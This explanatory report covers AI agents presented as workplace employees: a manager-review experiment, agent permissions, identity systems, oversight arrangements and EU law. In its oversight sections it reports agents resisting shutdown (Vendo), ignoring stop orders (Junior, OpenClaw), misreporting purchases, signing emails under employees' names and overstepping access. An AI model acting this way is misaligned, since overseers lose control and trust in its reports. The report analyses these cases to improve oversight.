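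One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human who had joined the team six months earlier.

Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked a real error, so it falls if the manager flags everything to be safe. The main measure, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A manager who catches 40% of the errors and is right about 70% of flags gets an F1 of 0.51.

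Across all the managers, calling the author an AI employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The picture changed among managers who had said in the survey that their own company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts:

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Companies that list agents: AI tool | Companies that list agents: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
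| F1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when a wrong request had a cost | 46% | 49% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 57% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gave a reason for the effect. People who get something wrong in a spreadsheet see the mistake as their own, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made it. Managers may also assume that their company wouldn't have assigned them a bad employee. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin makes an error, colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake.

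### 16%, 18% and the missing condition

Sources give two figures for the loss of accuracy, 16% and 18%, which seem to describe different measures. The March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues gives 16%, the fall in F1 from 0.44 to 0.37, and HCAMag reports the same figure from a July version of the paper. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), an article in Harvard Business Review by members of the team gave 18%. The March draft does not contain that number. Its closest match is the fall in the share of errors caught, from 37% to 30%, or about 19%. The article may have used this measure with slightly different data.

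The 16% and 18% figures both apply only at companies where agents are already on the organisation chart, and that condition matters much more than which figure is used. BCG's summary attributes the result to a study of more than 1,200 managers but omits the condition. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the result as an effect on managers in general. In the draft, managers at other companies caught 42% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 44% when they thought ALEX-3 had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

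The headline figure also comes from a small group of managers. If the survey's 23% held among the 813 managers who returned, about 190 of them worked at companies that list agents, or about 60 for each description of the author. Even so, the increase in requests for another reviewer is clear, since chance alone would produce so large a gap between the two kinds of company only about 0.4% of the time. For F1 that probability is about 3%. For the two shifts in responsibility it is between 6% and 8%, which does not meet the usual 5% standard.

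Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but the draft does not say whether they also registered this division of the sample. This matters because a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup with a striking result. The team also divided the managers by daily use of AI, by industry and by company size, and none of these divisions reproduced the whole pattern. At companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, though, managers also assigned more of the responsibility to the AI when the author was ALEX-3. Repeating the experiment with several hundred managers from companies that list agents would show whether the result holds, at fairly low cost.

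Even a successful replication would not show whether the organisation chart itself has an effect, because the researchers did not decide which companies put agents on it. Companies that do are larger and more often in technology or finance, and the managers who reported it were more junior on average. These or other differences, rather than the chart, might explain why their managers respond to the label. A company considering adding agents to its chart therefore can't infer that its managers will become less careful.

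The descriptions of the author differed in more than the name. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves, while ALEX-3 was described as having six months of service and having done the drafting. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established colleague, but length of service is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The human Alex had been on the team as long as ALEX-3, and managers in that group caught about as many errors as the tool group.

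HCAMag writes that only the human's work got the careful scrutiny one would expect, but this goes further than the figures in the draft. Across the whole sample, managers were equally accurate when reviewing Alex's documents and the tool's. About a quarter of the managers in each of these two groups later failed to identify who had written the documents, compared with about one in ten of those given ALEX-3's.

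### Asking for a second reviewer

Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG authors, told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amounted to "passing the buck" and made more work for somebody else. The experiment's scoring suggests a kinder interpretation of those requests.

When requesting a second review carried no penalty, nearly every manager wanted one. The researchers therefore asked again with tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers caught only 41% of the errors on average, so requesting a review was the right decision for many of them, yet fewer than half of the tool group did so.

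At companies that list agents, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work made the right decision about 17 percentage points more often than those reviewing the tool's. They checked less well but asked for help more often, which is sensible if they knew their checking was poor. Asking for help takes a second person's time, but the documents would probably have been worse if the managers had missed the same errors and signed anyway.

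The shift in responsibility is harder to excuse because a company can't discipline or sue an agent, so any blame that a manager assigns to ALEX-3 falls on nobody. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, in which people see an employee paired with an AI as the main person responsible, even when this is unfair. The two findings are compatible because Wiles and colleagues asked managers to judge their own responsibility, and a manager may feel less responsible for an agent's error but still get most of the blame from others.

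### How many companies list agents, and what their managers feel

In the survey, 31% of managers said that their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their companies list agents on a chart. These are shares of managers, not companies, and several managers may work for the same large employer. The chart question also covered "work charts", so a manager could have answered yes because of a diagram of who handles invoices. About 85% of the managers were American, and the rest came from Canada and the European Union. These practices are clearly not rare, though a random sample of companies could easily give lower figures.

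At companies that list agents, 66% of managers said that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. But managers at these companies caught slightly fewer errors than other managers, even when they believed that a tool had written the documents, so asking managers how thoroughly they review is a poor substitute for testing them.

Press reports have also mixed up the survey and the experiment. Rogelberg writes that managers who were given an AI employee became 7% more worried about being replaced and 10% less trusting of how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. About one manager in five reported such worries in every group. The survey did find more worry and less trust where leaders call AI a teammate. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) also links such language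 from leaders to more uncertainty about professional identity. These findings are correlations, and leaders who plan to replace staff may be more inclined to talk about AI this way.

Reading about ALEX-3 did not make managers better at finding the errors, but it did change one attitude. It raised the share who would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 percentage points, from 58%. Companies that name their agents to make them more acceptable may be right that this works, at least for managers.

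### A chat desk, a 20-minute review and a junior colleague

Random assignment makes it very likely that Alibaba's agent caused the fall in ratings on the chats it handled, but a Taobao service desk differs from an HR office, so the result may not apply there. Somebody who supervises a junior colleague learns where that colleague is weak, explains what went wrong and changes the tasks accordingly. Alibaba's workers could only watch and take over, in chats that lasted about eight minutes with customers they would probably never meet again. They came across the agent two or three times a day for 17 days. A manager who worked with the same agent for a year might become much better at judging when to step in, or might stop monitoring it.

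The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts had even less evidence of its accuracy, because one sentence in the instructions simply told them they had worked with it for six months. In a real office, they would have seen six months of its job descriptions or budgets, and checking less would be reasonable if nearly all of those had been correct. Checking less was a mistake in the experiment because the researchers had planted errors in the documents. Whether it is a mistake at work depends on how often the agent is wrong, and on whether the manager has found that out or has only been reassured by the agent's name and its place on the organisation chart.

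Conditions in the experiment were also unusually good for careful checking. The managers had 20 minutes with nothing else to do, and they knew that their task was to find errors. They couldn't consult colleagues or past files, which might have helped, but they also didn't have meetings to attend or dozens of documents to review. Kuse's founder stopped reading what the company's agents produced because there was too much of it, and a single short session can't reproduce that fatigue.

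The label also matters less than the quality of the agent's work. If a tool makes 100 errors and managers catch 37, they miss 63. With ALEX-3's name on the same work, they miss 70, about a ninth more. If ALEX-3 made half as many errors, managers who caught the same share of them would miss 35.

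## What the agents were allowed to see and do

Supervisors miss some of an agent's mistakes, and the harm those mistakes do depends largely on what the agent can reach. The operators of the live trials made very different choices about this:

| Agent | Account | Could read | Could change | Could message | Could spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | Its own, in Slack and company email | HR records, through administrator access | Not reported in detail | Staff, with at most three direct messages per person per day | Nothing reported |
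| Team Agent | Its own service account | Team chats, plus files that an administrator or colleague had shared | Documents, bug reports, meetings | Team chats, plus individuals on an approved list | Nothing reported |
| Claudius, phase two | Its own, in Slack | Stock, cost prices, customer records, the web | Prices and customer records | Customers in Slack | Nothing without a human |
| Luna | Its own email and phone number | Bank account, sales data, camera images | Stock, prices, website, staff rota | Anyone, by email, phone or social media | A $100,000 budget, by company card |
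| Six agents in *Agents of Chaos* | Their own, in email and Discord | Everything on their own virtual machines | Any of their files, including their own instructions | Anyone by email, plus members of their Discord server | Nothing reported, apart from computing |

Luna's row combines Andon Labs' list of what it provided, as quoted by Blooloop, with the list in Luna's own post. Sarkar doesn't say what Ivy's administrator access covered, but in most HR systems administrators can edit records as well as read them.

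The table doesn't show how strictly each limit was enforced. Ivy's limit of three messages was set only in its written procedures, so it held only as long as the model followed them. Anthropic gave Claudius no payment tool, so an employee could talk it into a bad purchase, but Claudius couldn't make the payment.

### A person's login or an account of its own

An agent can work through a person's login, which lets it do whatever that person can do, or through a service account with its own permissions. Every agent in the table had at least one account of its own. Elsewhere, it is common for people to give an agent their own work password, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

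If an agent uses an HR manager's login to change an employee's start date, the log shows that the manager made the change. The manager can't easily prove otherwise, and a manager who did make a bad change could blame the agent. The company has lost non-repudiation, a record reliable enough that people can't deny what they did. If the agent uses a service account, the log correctly shows that the agent made the change, but it may not show which of several colleagues asked for it, which an investigator also needs to know.

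Neither design controls what name an agent signs on an email. Mona, the café agent, wrote to regulators under the names of two of its employees, and the regulators saw the signatures but not the account log.

The choice of account also affects what people can access through the agent. Anthropic argues that a person's login suits a private assistant but not an agent in a shared channel, partly because the agent may still be working long after the person who asked has logged off. A service account avoids this problem, but Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude Tag to read it if an administrator has given the channel access.

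Whoever adds a colleague to a channel in effect decides what that colleague can find out, because newcomers can usually talk to Claude and read its answers. Tenable, a security company that works with Anthropic, says that inviting people to a channel gives them no new permissions, but this is true only of their own accounts.

Administrators can prevent the agent from revealing restricted documents to a channel by limiting it to documents that every member may open, but in a large channel there may be few of these. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of being allowed to open a given document, independently of the others. The chance that everyone may open it is 66% in a channel of four (0.9⁴) and 12% in a channel of 20 (0.9²⁰). Real permissions follow teams and departments, so the chance usually falls less steeply as channels grow.

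### Least privilege

Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its work requires, long predates AI agents but is harder to apply to them. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Unlike a payroll program, which makes the same calls every month, an agent told to arrange a new employee's first day may try an approach that nobody considered.

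One partial safeguard is to grant read and write access separately. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has read-only access to the company's data warehouse in a general channel but can also write to it in the data team's private channel. An agent with read-only access can still leak the data but can't delete or corrupt it.

Another safeguard is to require human approval before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email outside the company. Approval works best when requests are rare. NIST compares agents that ask too often to criminals who send a victim login prompts until the victim taps "allow". It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. Team Agent's cascading document edits were hard to reverse, even though most editors have an undo button.

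Spending limits have to cover computing as well as purchases. A limit on Cass's payment card, for example, would not have reduced the computing bill for its failed attempt to buy paperclips. Administrators of Claude Tag can cap how much text the model processes, for each channel and for the whole organisation, according to Fortune (2026).

Expiry limits how long someone can use a stolen permission. Many agents use API keys that work for months, and people often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If the keys that Cass published had expired after an hour, most strangers who found the page would have been unable to use them.

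Revocation means withdrawing access before it expires. It is simpler when the agent has a service account, because an administrator can disable that one account instead of searching dozens of employees' accounts for access they gave the agent. But revocation stops only future requests and can't retrieve a file the agent has already posted.

Agents need these limits even when their actions are well logged. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes how a hijacked agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or alter contracts. Those actions would look legitimate in the log because the agent's account was authorised to take them.

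Anthropic gives conflicting advice on how much access to grant. In its article on agent identity, it says that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it "generous access from the start" and cut back later. In the same passage, it advises starting with a few channels, reading the logs and extending access "one deliberate grant at a time". The second approach is closer to least privilege. The first probably makes the agent more useful early on, but a company discovers an unnecessary permission only after the agent has had it for a while. Anthropic charges for Claude Tag by usage, so it benefits when customers connect more systems.

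### What a leave query requires

Suppose a company with 200 employees wants an agent that answers questions about leave in Slack. It could do that with four permissions:

1. Read direct messages sent to it, and reply to the sender.
2. Call a single function that returns the sender's own leave balance. The surrounding software fills in the sender's work email, and the model can't change it.
3. Read the leave policy and the list of public holidays.
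4. Open a case for the HR team, without being able to read or edit other cases.

The second permission does most to protect privacy. The function has no input for a colleague's name, so a user cannot persuade the model to look up a colleague's data. If the model could enter any employee's email address, privacy would depend on it refusing such requests, as Ivy did the one time somebody is known to have tried. The agent can still misread the policy or misstate a balance, but the wrong answer goes to the person best placed to notice it.

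Employees would soon ask for more. Each further permission makes the agent more useful and raises the cost of a mistake:

| Added permission | What the agent can now do | What a mistake or a successful trick could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a leave request for the sender | Book a holiday, subject to the manager's approval | Request the wrong dates, which the manager can reject |
| Read leave dates for the sender's own team, if the sender manages one | Tell a manager who is away next week | Reveal one team's absences |
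| Edit leave balances | Correct an error without involving HR | Give many employees the wrong balance before anyone notices |
| Full HR administrator access | Answer questions about pay and contracts, and update personal details | Expose or alter all 200 employees' records, or send salaries to the wrong bank account |

Suppose the company gets 100 requests a month, with 60 about balances and policy, 20 about booking leave and 10 from managers asking who is away. The four basic permissions and the first two additions cover those 90. Administrator access would let the agent settle some of the other ten, and wider access might well have helped Ivy on its poor days. But those ten requests would carry nearly all the risk of serious harm. The agent can instead open a case for each of them, which takes a human perhaps an hour or two a month.

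Ivy's job went beyond leave queries, so it needed more than these permissions, but most of the additions could have been small. To post birthday and anniversary messages, for example, an agent needs to read two dates for each employee but doesn't need to see or change salaries.

### Team Agent's controls

Google's Team Agent had the most carefully designed controls of any agent in the table. Each team got its own copy, with a separate memory, and every member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined. Qadri and colleagues describe the controls that applied from then on:

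- The agent worked through a service account, so a team could give it access in the same way as a human colleague.
- An administrator on the team chose the folders, documents and parts of the bug tracker that it could open by default. Other members could share further files with it.
- The team could set up a list of people whom the agent was allowed to message privately, limited to those who had agreed to it.
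- Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it.
- The software sealed one-to-one chats, so what somebody told the agent privately did not reach the copy of it that was active in the group.
- A team could withdraw access at any time by removing the agent from the chat or changing a document's permissions.

Qadri and colleagues report no case in which the agent bypassed any of these controls. The problems they describe arose while the software was apparently working as designed.

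In one case, a participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. The agent was allowed to open the folder, and the participant had not tagged the poster #NoAgent. To prevent the mistake, the participant would have had to foresee that a casual remark might prompt the agent to share the file, and few people label every draft in case that happens.

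The messaging list failed in a different way. One participant complained about getting private messages from the agent and could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The list was meant to prevent this, but the participant didn't seem to know about it. Qadri and colleagues point to the administrator's role in setting up and explaining the list. The developers could have reduced the problem by having the agent ask in its first private message whether the person wanted any more.

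Sealing private chats protected confidences but made the agent less useful. One participant compared the agent with a good program manager, whom colleagues tell things they would rather not say in the group. If an engineer privately admits that a component will be two weeks late, the manager can rearrange the schedule without saying why. Team Agent could not use anything it learned in private chats, because its developers preferred a rule that software could enforce to a judgement that the agent might get wrong.

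Some teams used one copy of the agent, with one memory, in several chats. One participant feared that it would reveal to a group of 1,500 people something it had learned in a group of 20. Another, who discussed sensitive topics at an early stage in a chat for team leads, wanted an agent that would remember those discussions but not repeat what should stay private. The study reports no such leak, but these fears help explain why some people moved sensitive conversations out of the agent's view.

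### Access and permission to pass on

The poster shows the difference between having access to information and having permission to pass it on. An access system controls whether an account can open a file. Whether to pass the contents on also depends on who will receive them, when, and what the owner expects. Colleagues who can all open a folder may still expect each other to wait until a draft is ready before sharing it.

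Software can handle part of this, for example with a rule that the agent may repeat a fact in a chat only if everyone there could open its source. This would keep the memories of the 20-person group out of the group of 1,500, since most of the larger group could not read the smaller group's chat. It would also protect the team leads' discussions. But it would not have stopped Team Agent from sharing the poster if, as seems likely, everyone in the chat could already open the team's folder.

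The rule also fails when an agent combines sources. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of the combined data. Suppose the office calendar shows the chief executive meeting a recruiter who specialises in finance directors, and the organisation chart shows that the company already has one. Everyone is allowed to read both, but an agent that mentions the connection in the team chat could start a rumour that the finance director is about to be dismissed.

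In cases like these, an employer has to rely on the model's discretion, which was the agents' weakest area in the simulated workdays. People find this difficult too, and one participant in the Google study said even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team's discussion. An agent could often avoid the problem by asking the owner first, which in the case of the poster would have taken one private message.

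### Claude Tag's separate identities

Anthropic has built some of these distinctions into Claude Tag. Each private channel gets its own identity, with separate access and memory, while all public channels in a workspace share one. Anthropic says nothing Claude learns in a private channel appears in the wider workspace. This would address the fear about the 1,500 people if the group of 20 uses a private channel.

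Claude Tag also keeps passwords and keys away from the model. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent works in a sandbox that contains no stored credentials. Its requests to other systems go through a program called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the administrator's rules and adds the key. (Requests to the code-hosting service GitHub go through a separate proxy.) An agent can't give a stranger a key it has never seen, so this design would have prevented the worst part of Cass's leak. A stranger might still persuade the agent to misuse the systems the key opens.

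One of Anthropic's original assurances no longer fully holds. When it introduced the identity system, the company said that a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents", because no personal logins were involved. Claude can now use a consenting person's own accounts in a channel, so it does some of its work there with that person's permissions and under their name. Anthropic designed Claude to treat other people's posts in the thread as information rather than instructions, and in some cases Claude holds the result for the person to review before posting it. These precautions are sensible, but the privacy of personal documents now depends partly on people reading a consent request and on Claude ignoring a colleague's instructions.

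Fortune reported that, at the launch, Anthropic suggested people message Claude directly when working with personnel data. Claude then works through the person's own account and can reach only what that person can. Anthropic is therefore recommending this older design, rather than its shared agent, for much HR work.

Anthropic has said that it plans a version for organisations with complex clearance rules, in which Claude would act only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's own permissions allowed it. A channel member who can't open the code repository directly would then no longer be able to read it through Claude.

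### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Companies use Microsoft's Entra to manage employees' logins, and its Agent ID extension, now generally available, does the same for agents. An agent working alone can obtain a token, a temporary digital pass, in its own name. When an agent works for somebody, Microsoft can issue a token that lists the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, which gives investigators both of the names they would need to trace a change.

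Each agent comes from a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. If a company uses one blueprint for its AI sales assistants in five regions, an administrator can withdraw a permission from all of them, or disable them all, in a single step. Microsoft also offers packages of permissions that need approval and expire after a set time unless somebody renews them.

The records are less clear than this design suggests. Some older systems accept only ordinary user accounts, so Microsoft lets a company give an agent one of those as well. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the audit log records anything the agent does through that account as a user's action. An investigator has to look up the account's identification number to learn that the user was software. If a company deletes the agent, this second account can no longer sign in, but it stays in the directory until an administrator removes it.

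### NIST's unfinished guidance

No official standard yet specifies how a company should control what its AI agents can see and do. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper to find out whether NIST should build a worked example from existing standards. One of their three proposed uses, in which agents manage calendars and draft policy documents, is close to an entry-level office job. The project would at first cover only agents inside a company, not an outside agent that writes to the company's staff.

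The paper consists largely of questions, including how an agent can prove it has authority for a particular action and how to tie that action to the human who authorised it. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security wanted much the same things. Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare were among those asking for agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and very fast revocation (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). The filings generally treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation, but incomplete for agents. Okta sells login software and would profit from such requirements, though the trials give independent reasons to want them.

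In mid-November, NIST still listed its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the project page now uses instead of AI.) NIST had released a summary of the responses but not the practice guide the project is meant to produce. A company that sets up an HR agent this winter therefore has to work out the agent's permissions from general security rules and vendors' manuals.

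## Who watched the agents, and who answered for them

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but somebody still has to notice its mistakes, correct them and answer for them. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, describe the strictest arrangement, in which an agent invited speakers to academic events and the organiser approved every step. Other operators left much more to the agent or to chance:

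| Function | In place | Partial or absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | DoubleAgents, Junior at Bota | Junior at Kuse (sensitive actions only), Claudius (purchases only), Luna (a dismissal, but not stock orders); none for Team Agent's unasked work, Alibaba's agent or *Agents of Chaos* | Ivy |
| Monitoring during work | DoubleAgents (a dashboard), Alibaba (a worker and two alarms) | Team Agent (colleagues saw its posts), Luna (Andon Labs stepped in at times), *Agents of Chaos* (owners noticed some failures) | Ivy, Junior, Claudius |
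| Escalation to a human | DoubleAgents (questions about unfamiliar cases), Ivy (fixed rules), Alibaba (alarms) | Luna (consulted Andon Labs on some problems), *Agents of Chaos* (agents failed to recognise their limits) | Junior, Team Agent, Claudius |
| Review and reversal afterwards | Claudius (the operators reversed an appointment) | Ivy (corrected procedures, but no known review of cases it kept), Team Agent (edits hard to reverse), DoubleAgents (daily summaries, but no way to unsend an email), *Agents of Chaos* (logs studied) | Junior, Luna, Alibaba |
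| Power to stop the agent | DoubleAgents (withhold approval), Team Agent (remove it from the chat), Alibaba (take over the chat), *Agents of Chaos* (change its permissions) | | Ivy, Junior, Claudius, Luna |
| A named person responsible | DoubleAgents (the organiser), Ivy (the chief executive), Alibaba (a worker for each chat), *Agents of Chaos* (the owner) | Team Agent (an administrator, for access), Luna (a company) | Junior, Claudius |

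The operators in the last column could presumably switch their agents off, but it is unclear who was responsible for that decision day to day.

Being able to stop an agent helps little when nobody is watching it. Team Agent's users could remove it at any time, but it still filled their documents with mistaken comments overnight. Requiring a person's approval avoids this problem because the agent can't act without it, but this takes up the person's time at every step.

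### Approving every email

Long and colleagues, at Columbia University, built DoubleAgents, an agent that invites seminar speakers, follows up with those who don't reply and schedules the talks. It first proposes a plan for the day, such as asking four speakers when they are free. Once the organiser approves the plan, the agent lists the emails to send, and after a second approval it drafts them. The organiser can edit each draft and must approve it before it goes out.

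The plans follow written policies, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails. If no policy covers a reply, such as a request to speak by video, the agent asks the organiser what to do and saves the answer as a new policy.

Two doctoral students used the agent for real events. One invited ten speakers for a seminar series in August 2025 and eleven for another in January 2026. The other invited five or six panellists to a conference workshop in September 2025.

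Before the first real email, each organiser spent two hours rehearsing with simulated versions of the people they planned to invite. Rehearsal for the first seminar series took five meetings over four days, partly because the researchers had trouble getting the software to run smoothly. The workshop needed two meetings. The seminar organiser rehearsed again before the second series and said that rehearsal "cannot be skipped".

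Long and colleagues did not report how long the approvals took, or how long the same job takes by hand. The seminar organiser said the agent saved a lot of time, which is plausible for a large event. If the agent saved three minutes per email, it would take 40 emails to make up for two hours of rehearsal. At four emails per speaker, an event with eleven speakers would just exceed that with 44 emails, while a panel of six would need only 24.

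The rehearsals caught some potentially embarrassing mistakes, which arose from facts the agent could not have found in the material it had. A previous organiser had discussed a Friday talk with one invitee, but the series had since moved to Thursdays, and the agent did not know this until the current organiser added a note. Another invitee had already talked about the seminar on Discord, so a standard invitation would have read oddly.

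Once the emails were live, the organiser mostly agreed with the agent. Over 11 days in January, the organiser accepted its suggestions to wait out a weekend, to answer two speakers before a third, and to move a speaker whose schedule had changed. The organiser rewrote one reply, to a speaker who had asked about funding, in a more personal style.

No count exists of the errors that organisers caught or missed in live drafts. A long run of approvals could mean that the agent was nearly always right, or that the organiser had stopped looking closely. To find out, the researchers could plant a wrong date in one of every 20 drafts, block those emails from being sent, and count how many the organiser approved.

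A laboratory study of the same system gives some reason to expect that users' attention fades. Ten people used it with simulated speakers on two days. Their trust in letting similar systems act for them rose from 3.2 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, while their opinion of AI's reliability hardly changed. One participant began to skim whatever the agent hadn't flagged, because it flagged anything it didn't understand. In a separate test, the component that raises these flags judged 93 of 100 messages correctly, so someone who reads only flagged messages will probably miss an important one eventually. Long and colleagues present the growing comfort as a success of the design, but it is a success only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

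Strict approval made it clear who was responsible for the emails, because the organiser had approved each one and they were sent from the organiser's own Gmail account. By contrast, when Mona, the café agent, wrote to regulators under two employees' names, the signatures did not reflect any person's decision.

### Telling an agent to stop

An instruction to stop, typed in a chat, is only another message to the agent, and the model may not follow it. Junior ignored a colleague who asked it to be less intense, and OpenClaw kept deleting emails while its user ordered it to stop.

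Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a less clear-cut refusal. About 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead and refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human.

An agent that shut down for anyone who asked would be easy to sabotage, and the person with the forged letter could have shut it down. A control that works outside the model and that known people operate is better. Team Agent's users, for example, removed it from a chat without needing its agreement.

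Whoever holds that control also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Vendo wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Anyone relying on those notes would have seen no reason to step in.

### What colleagues knew and agreed to

Asanify told its whole staff about Ivy, but Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that knowing might deter good ones. But if knowing would change applicants' decisions, they need to be told before they decide. At Alibaba, one alarm checked for customers who doubted who was answering them, which suggests that the company did not expect every customer to know.

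Google went furthest on consent. Qadri and colleagues describe signed agreements, but one participant still felt that Team Agent had been forced on the team. If an agent can't join until everyone has signed, a junior engineer who refuses keeps the whole team from using it, and may sign to avoid an argument. Refusing would be easier with an anonymous vote, or with an agent that ignored messages from anyone who had not signed.

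People also need a way to change their minds later. A personal setting that excluded everything they wrote would take less work than adding Team Agent's #NoAgent tag to each item, but the agent would then misunderstand more conversations.

Opting out of an HR agent is meaningful only if a human will answer the same questions reasonably quickly. If one employee in ten opted out at a company with 100 requests a month, a human would have about ten extra requests to answer. That is little extra work for letting people keep a question about sick leave away from an agent.

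### When the boss is an agent

Andon Labs legally employed Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Lichtenberg quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now." According to The Next Web, co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would overrule an illegal or unethical decision, but he did not consider the dismissal of the employee who had been late illegal or unethical. He also said the Stockholm café had passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

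These protections ensure that workers get paid and have someone to sue, but they do less to make a decision fair. The people who reviewed Luna's recommendation worked at the same small company that had prompted it. A fairer process would have let the employee appeal to someone uninvolved in the decision, perhaps an outside HR adviser.

The Next Web notes that liability is harder to settle when nobody takes responsibility for the agent. An agent can't legally employ anyone, so a person or company must be the employer, but that company might have no money of its own. If Luna's shop had been a separate company with only its original $100,000, it could have guaranteed pay only until that money ran out.

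### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI tools for employment and managing workers among the high-risk uses. Of these trials, only the Stockholm café clearly operated in the EU. Mona's screening of CVs would very likely count as high-risk, and so would Luna's advice on the dismissal if it had been given in the EU. An agent that only reports leave balances probably would not. Junior is harder to classify, because telling managers who has not responded could count as monitoring staff performance.

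The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what employers must do when they use a high-risk system. They must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at work;
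- tell people when it makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the start date for employment systems is now 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Only one of the standards had appeared by October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

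The amending law also relaxed a duty that applies to ordinary agents. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Someone supervising an agent today may therefore have less training than the Act will require of supervisors of high-risk systems from the end of 2027.

The law firm Cobalt confirms that the postponement did not delay the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These require suppliers to design an agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that interviews applicants by telephone and says it is an AI only when asked would probably break that rule in Europe.

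The Act has also banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with narrow exceptions. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An agent that judged from applicants' voices whether they were nervous would be illegal, but Team Agent's remarks about the mood of a typed message would probably fall outside the ban.

Employers may have to consult their staff before December 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* reproduces the passage that leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in force. Where national law already requires an employer to consult a works council about new technology, that duty probably also applies to an AI agent with a job title.

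For high-risk systems, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For Luna's late employee, it would have to mention the attendance rules and records, and the message from a human after which Luna changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal.

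The Act requires a qualified supervisor but not a minimum success rate. The qualified HR and finance managers who reviewed documents with planted errors missed more than half of the errors. An employer could probably comply with Article 26 without finding out how many mistakes its supervisors miss.

### Staff data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to a simple agent that answers staff questions about leave. The employer needs a legal basis for using staff data, must tell staff how it uses the data, and may use only what the purpose requires. A European company would therefore struggle to justify giving such an agent full access to HR records. The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to use the AI supplier's information for this assessment.

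Employees can generally ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, which would include an agent's notes about them. This could become awkward for companies. Kuse's AI wrote notes on Kuse's employees, and Ivy was supposed to remember individual preferences and corrections.

The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that have serious effects. Human review exempts a decision from this restriction only if the reviewer has real influence over the outcome. A reviewer who presses OK on every recommendation, as Kuse's founder admitted to doing with agents' work, would provide little protection.

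### Who pays for an agent's promise

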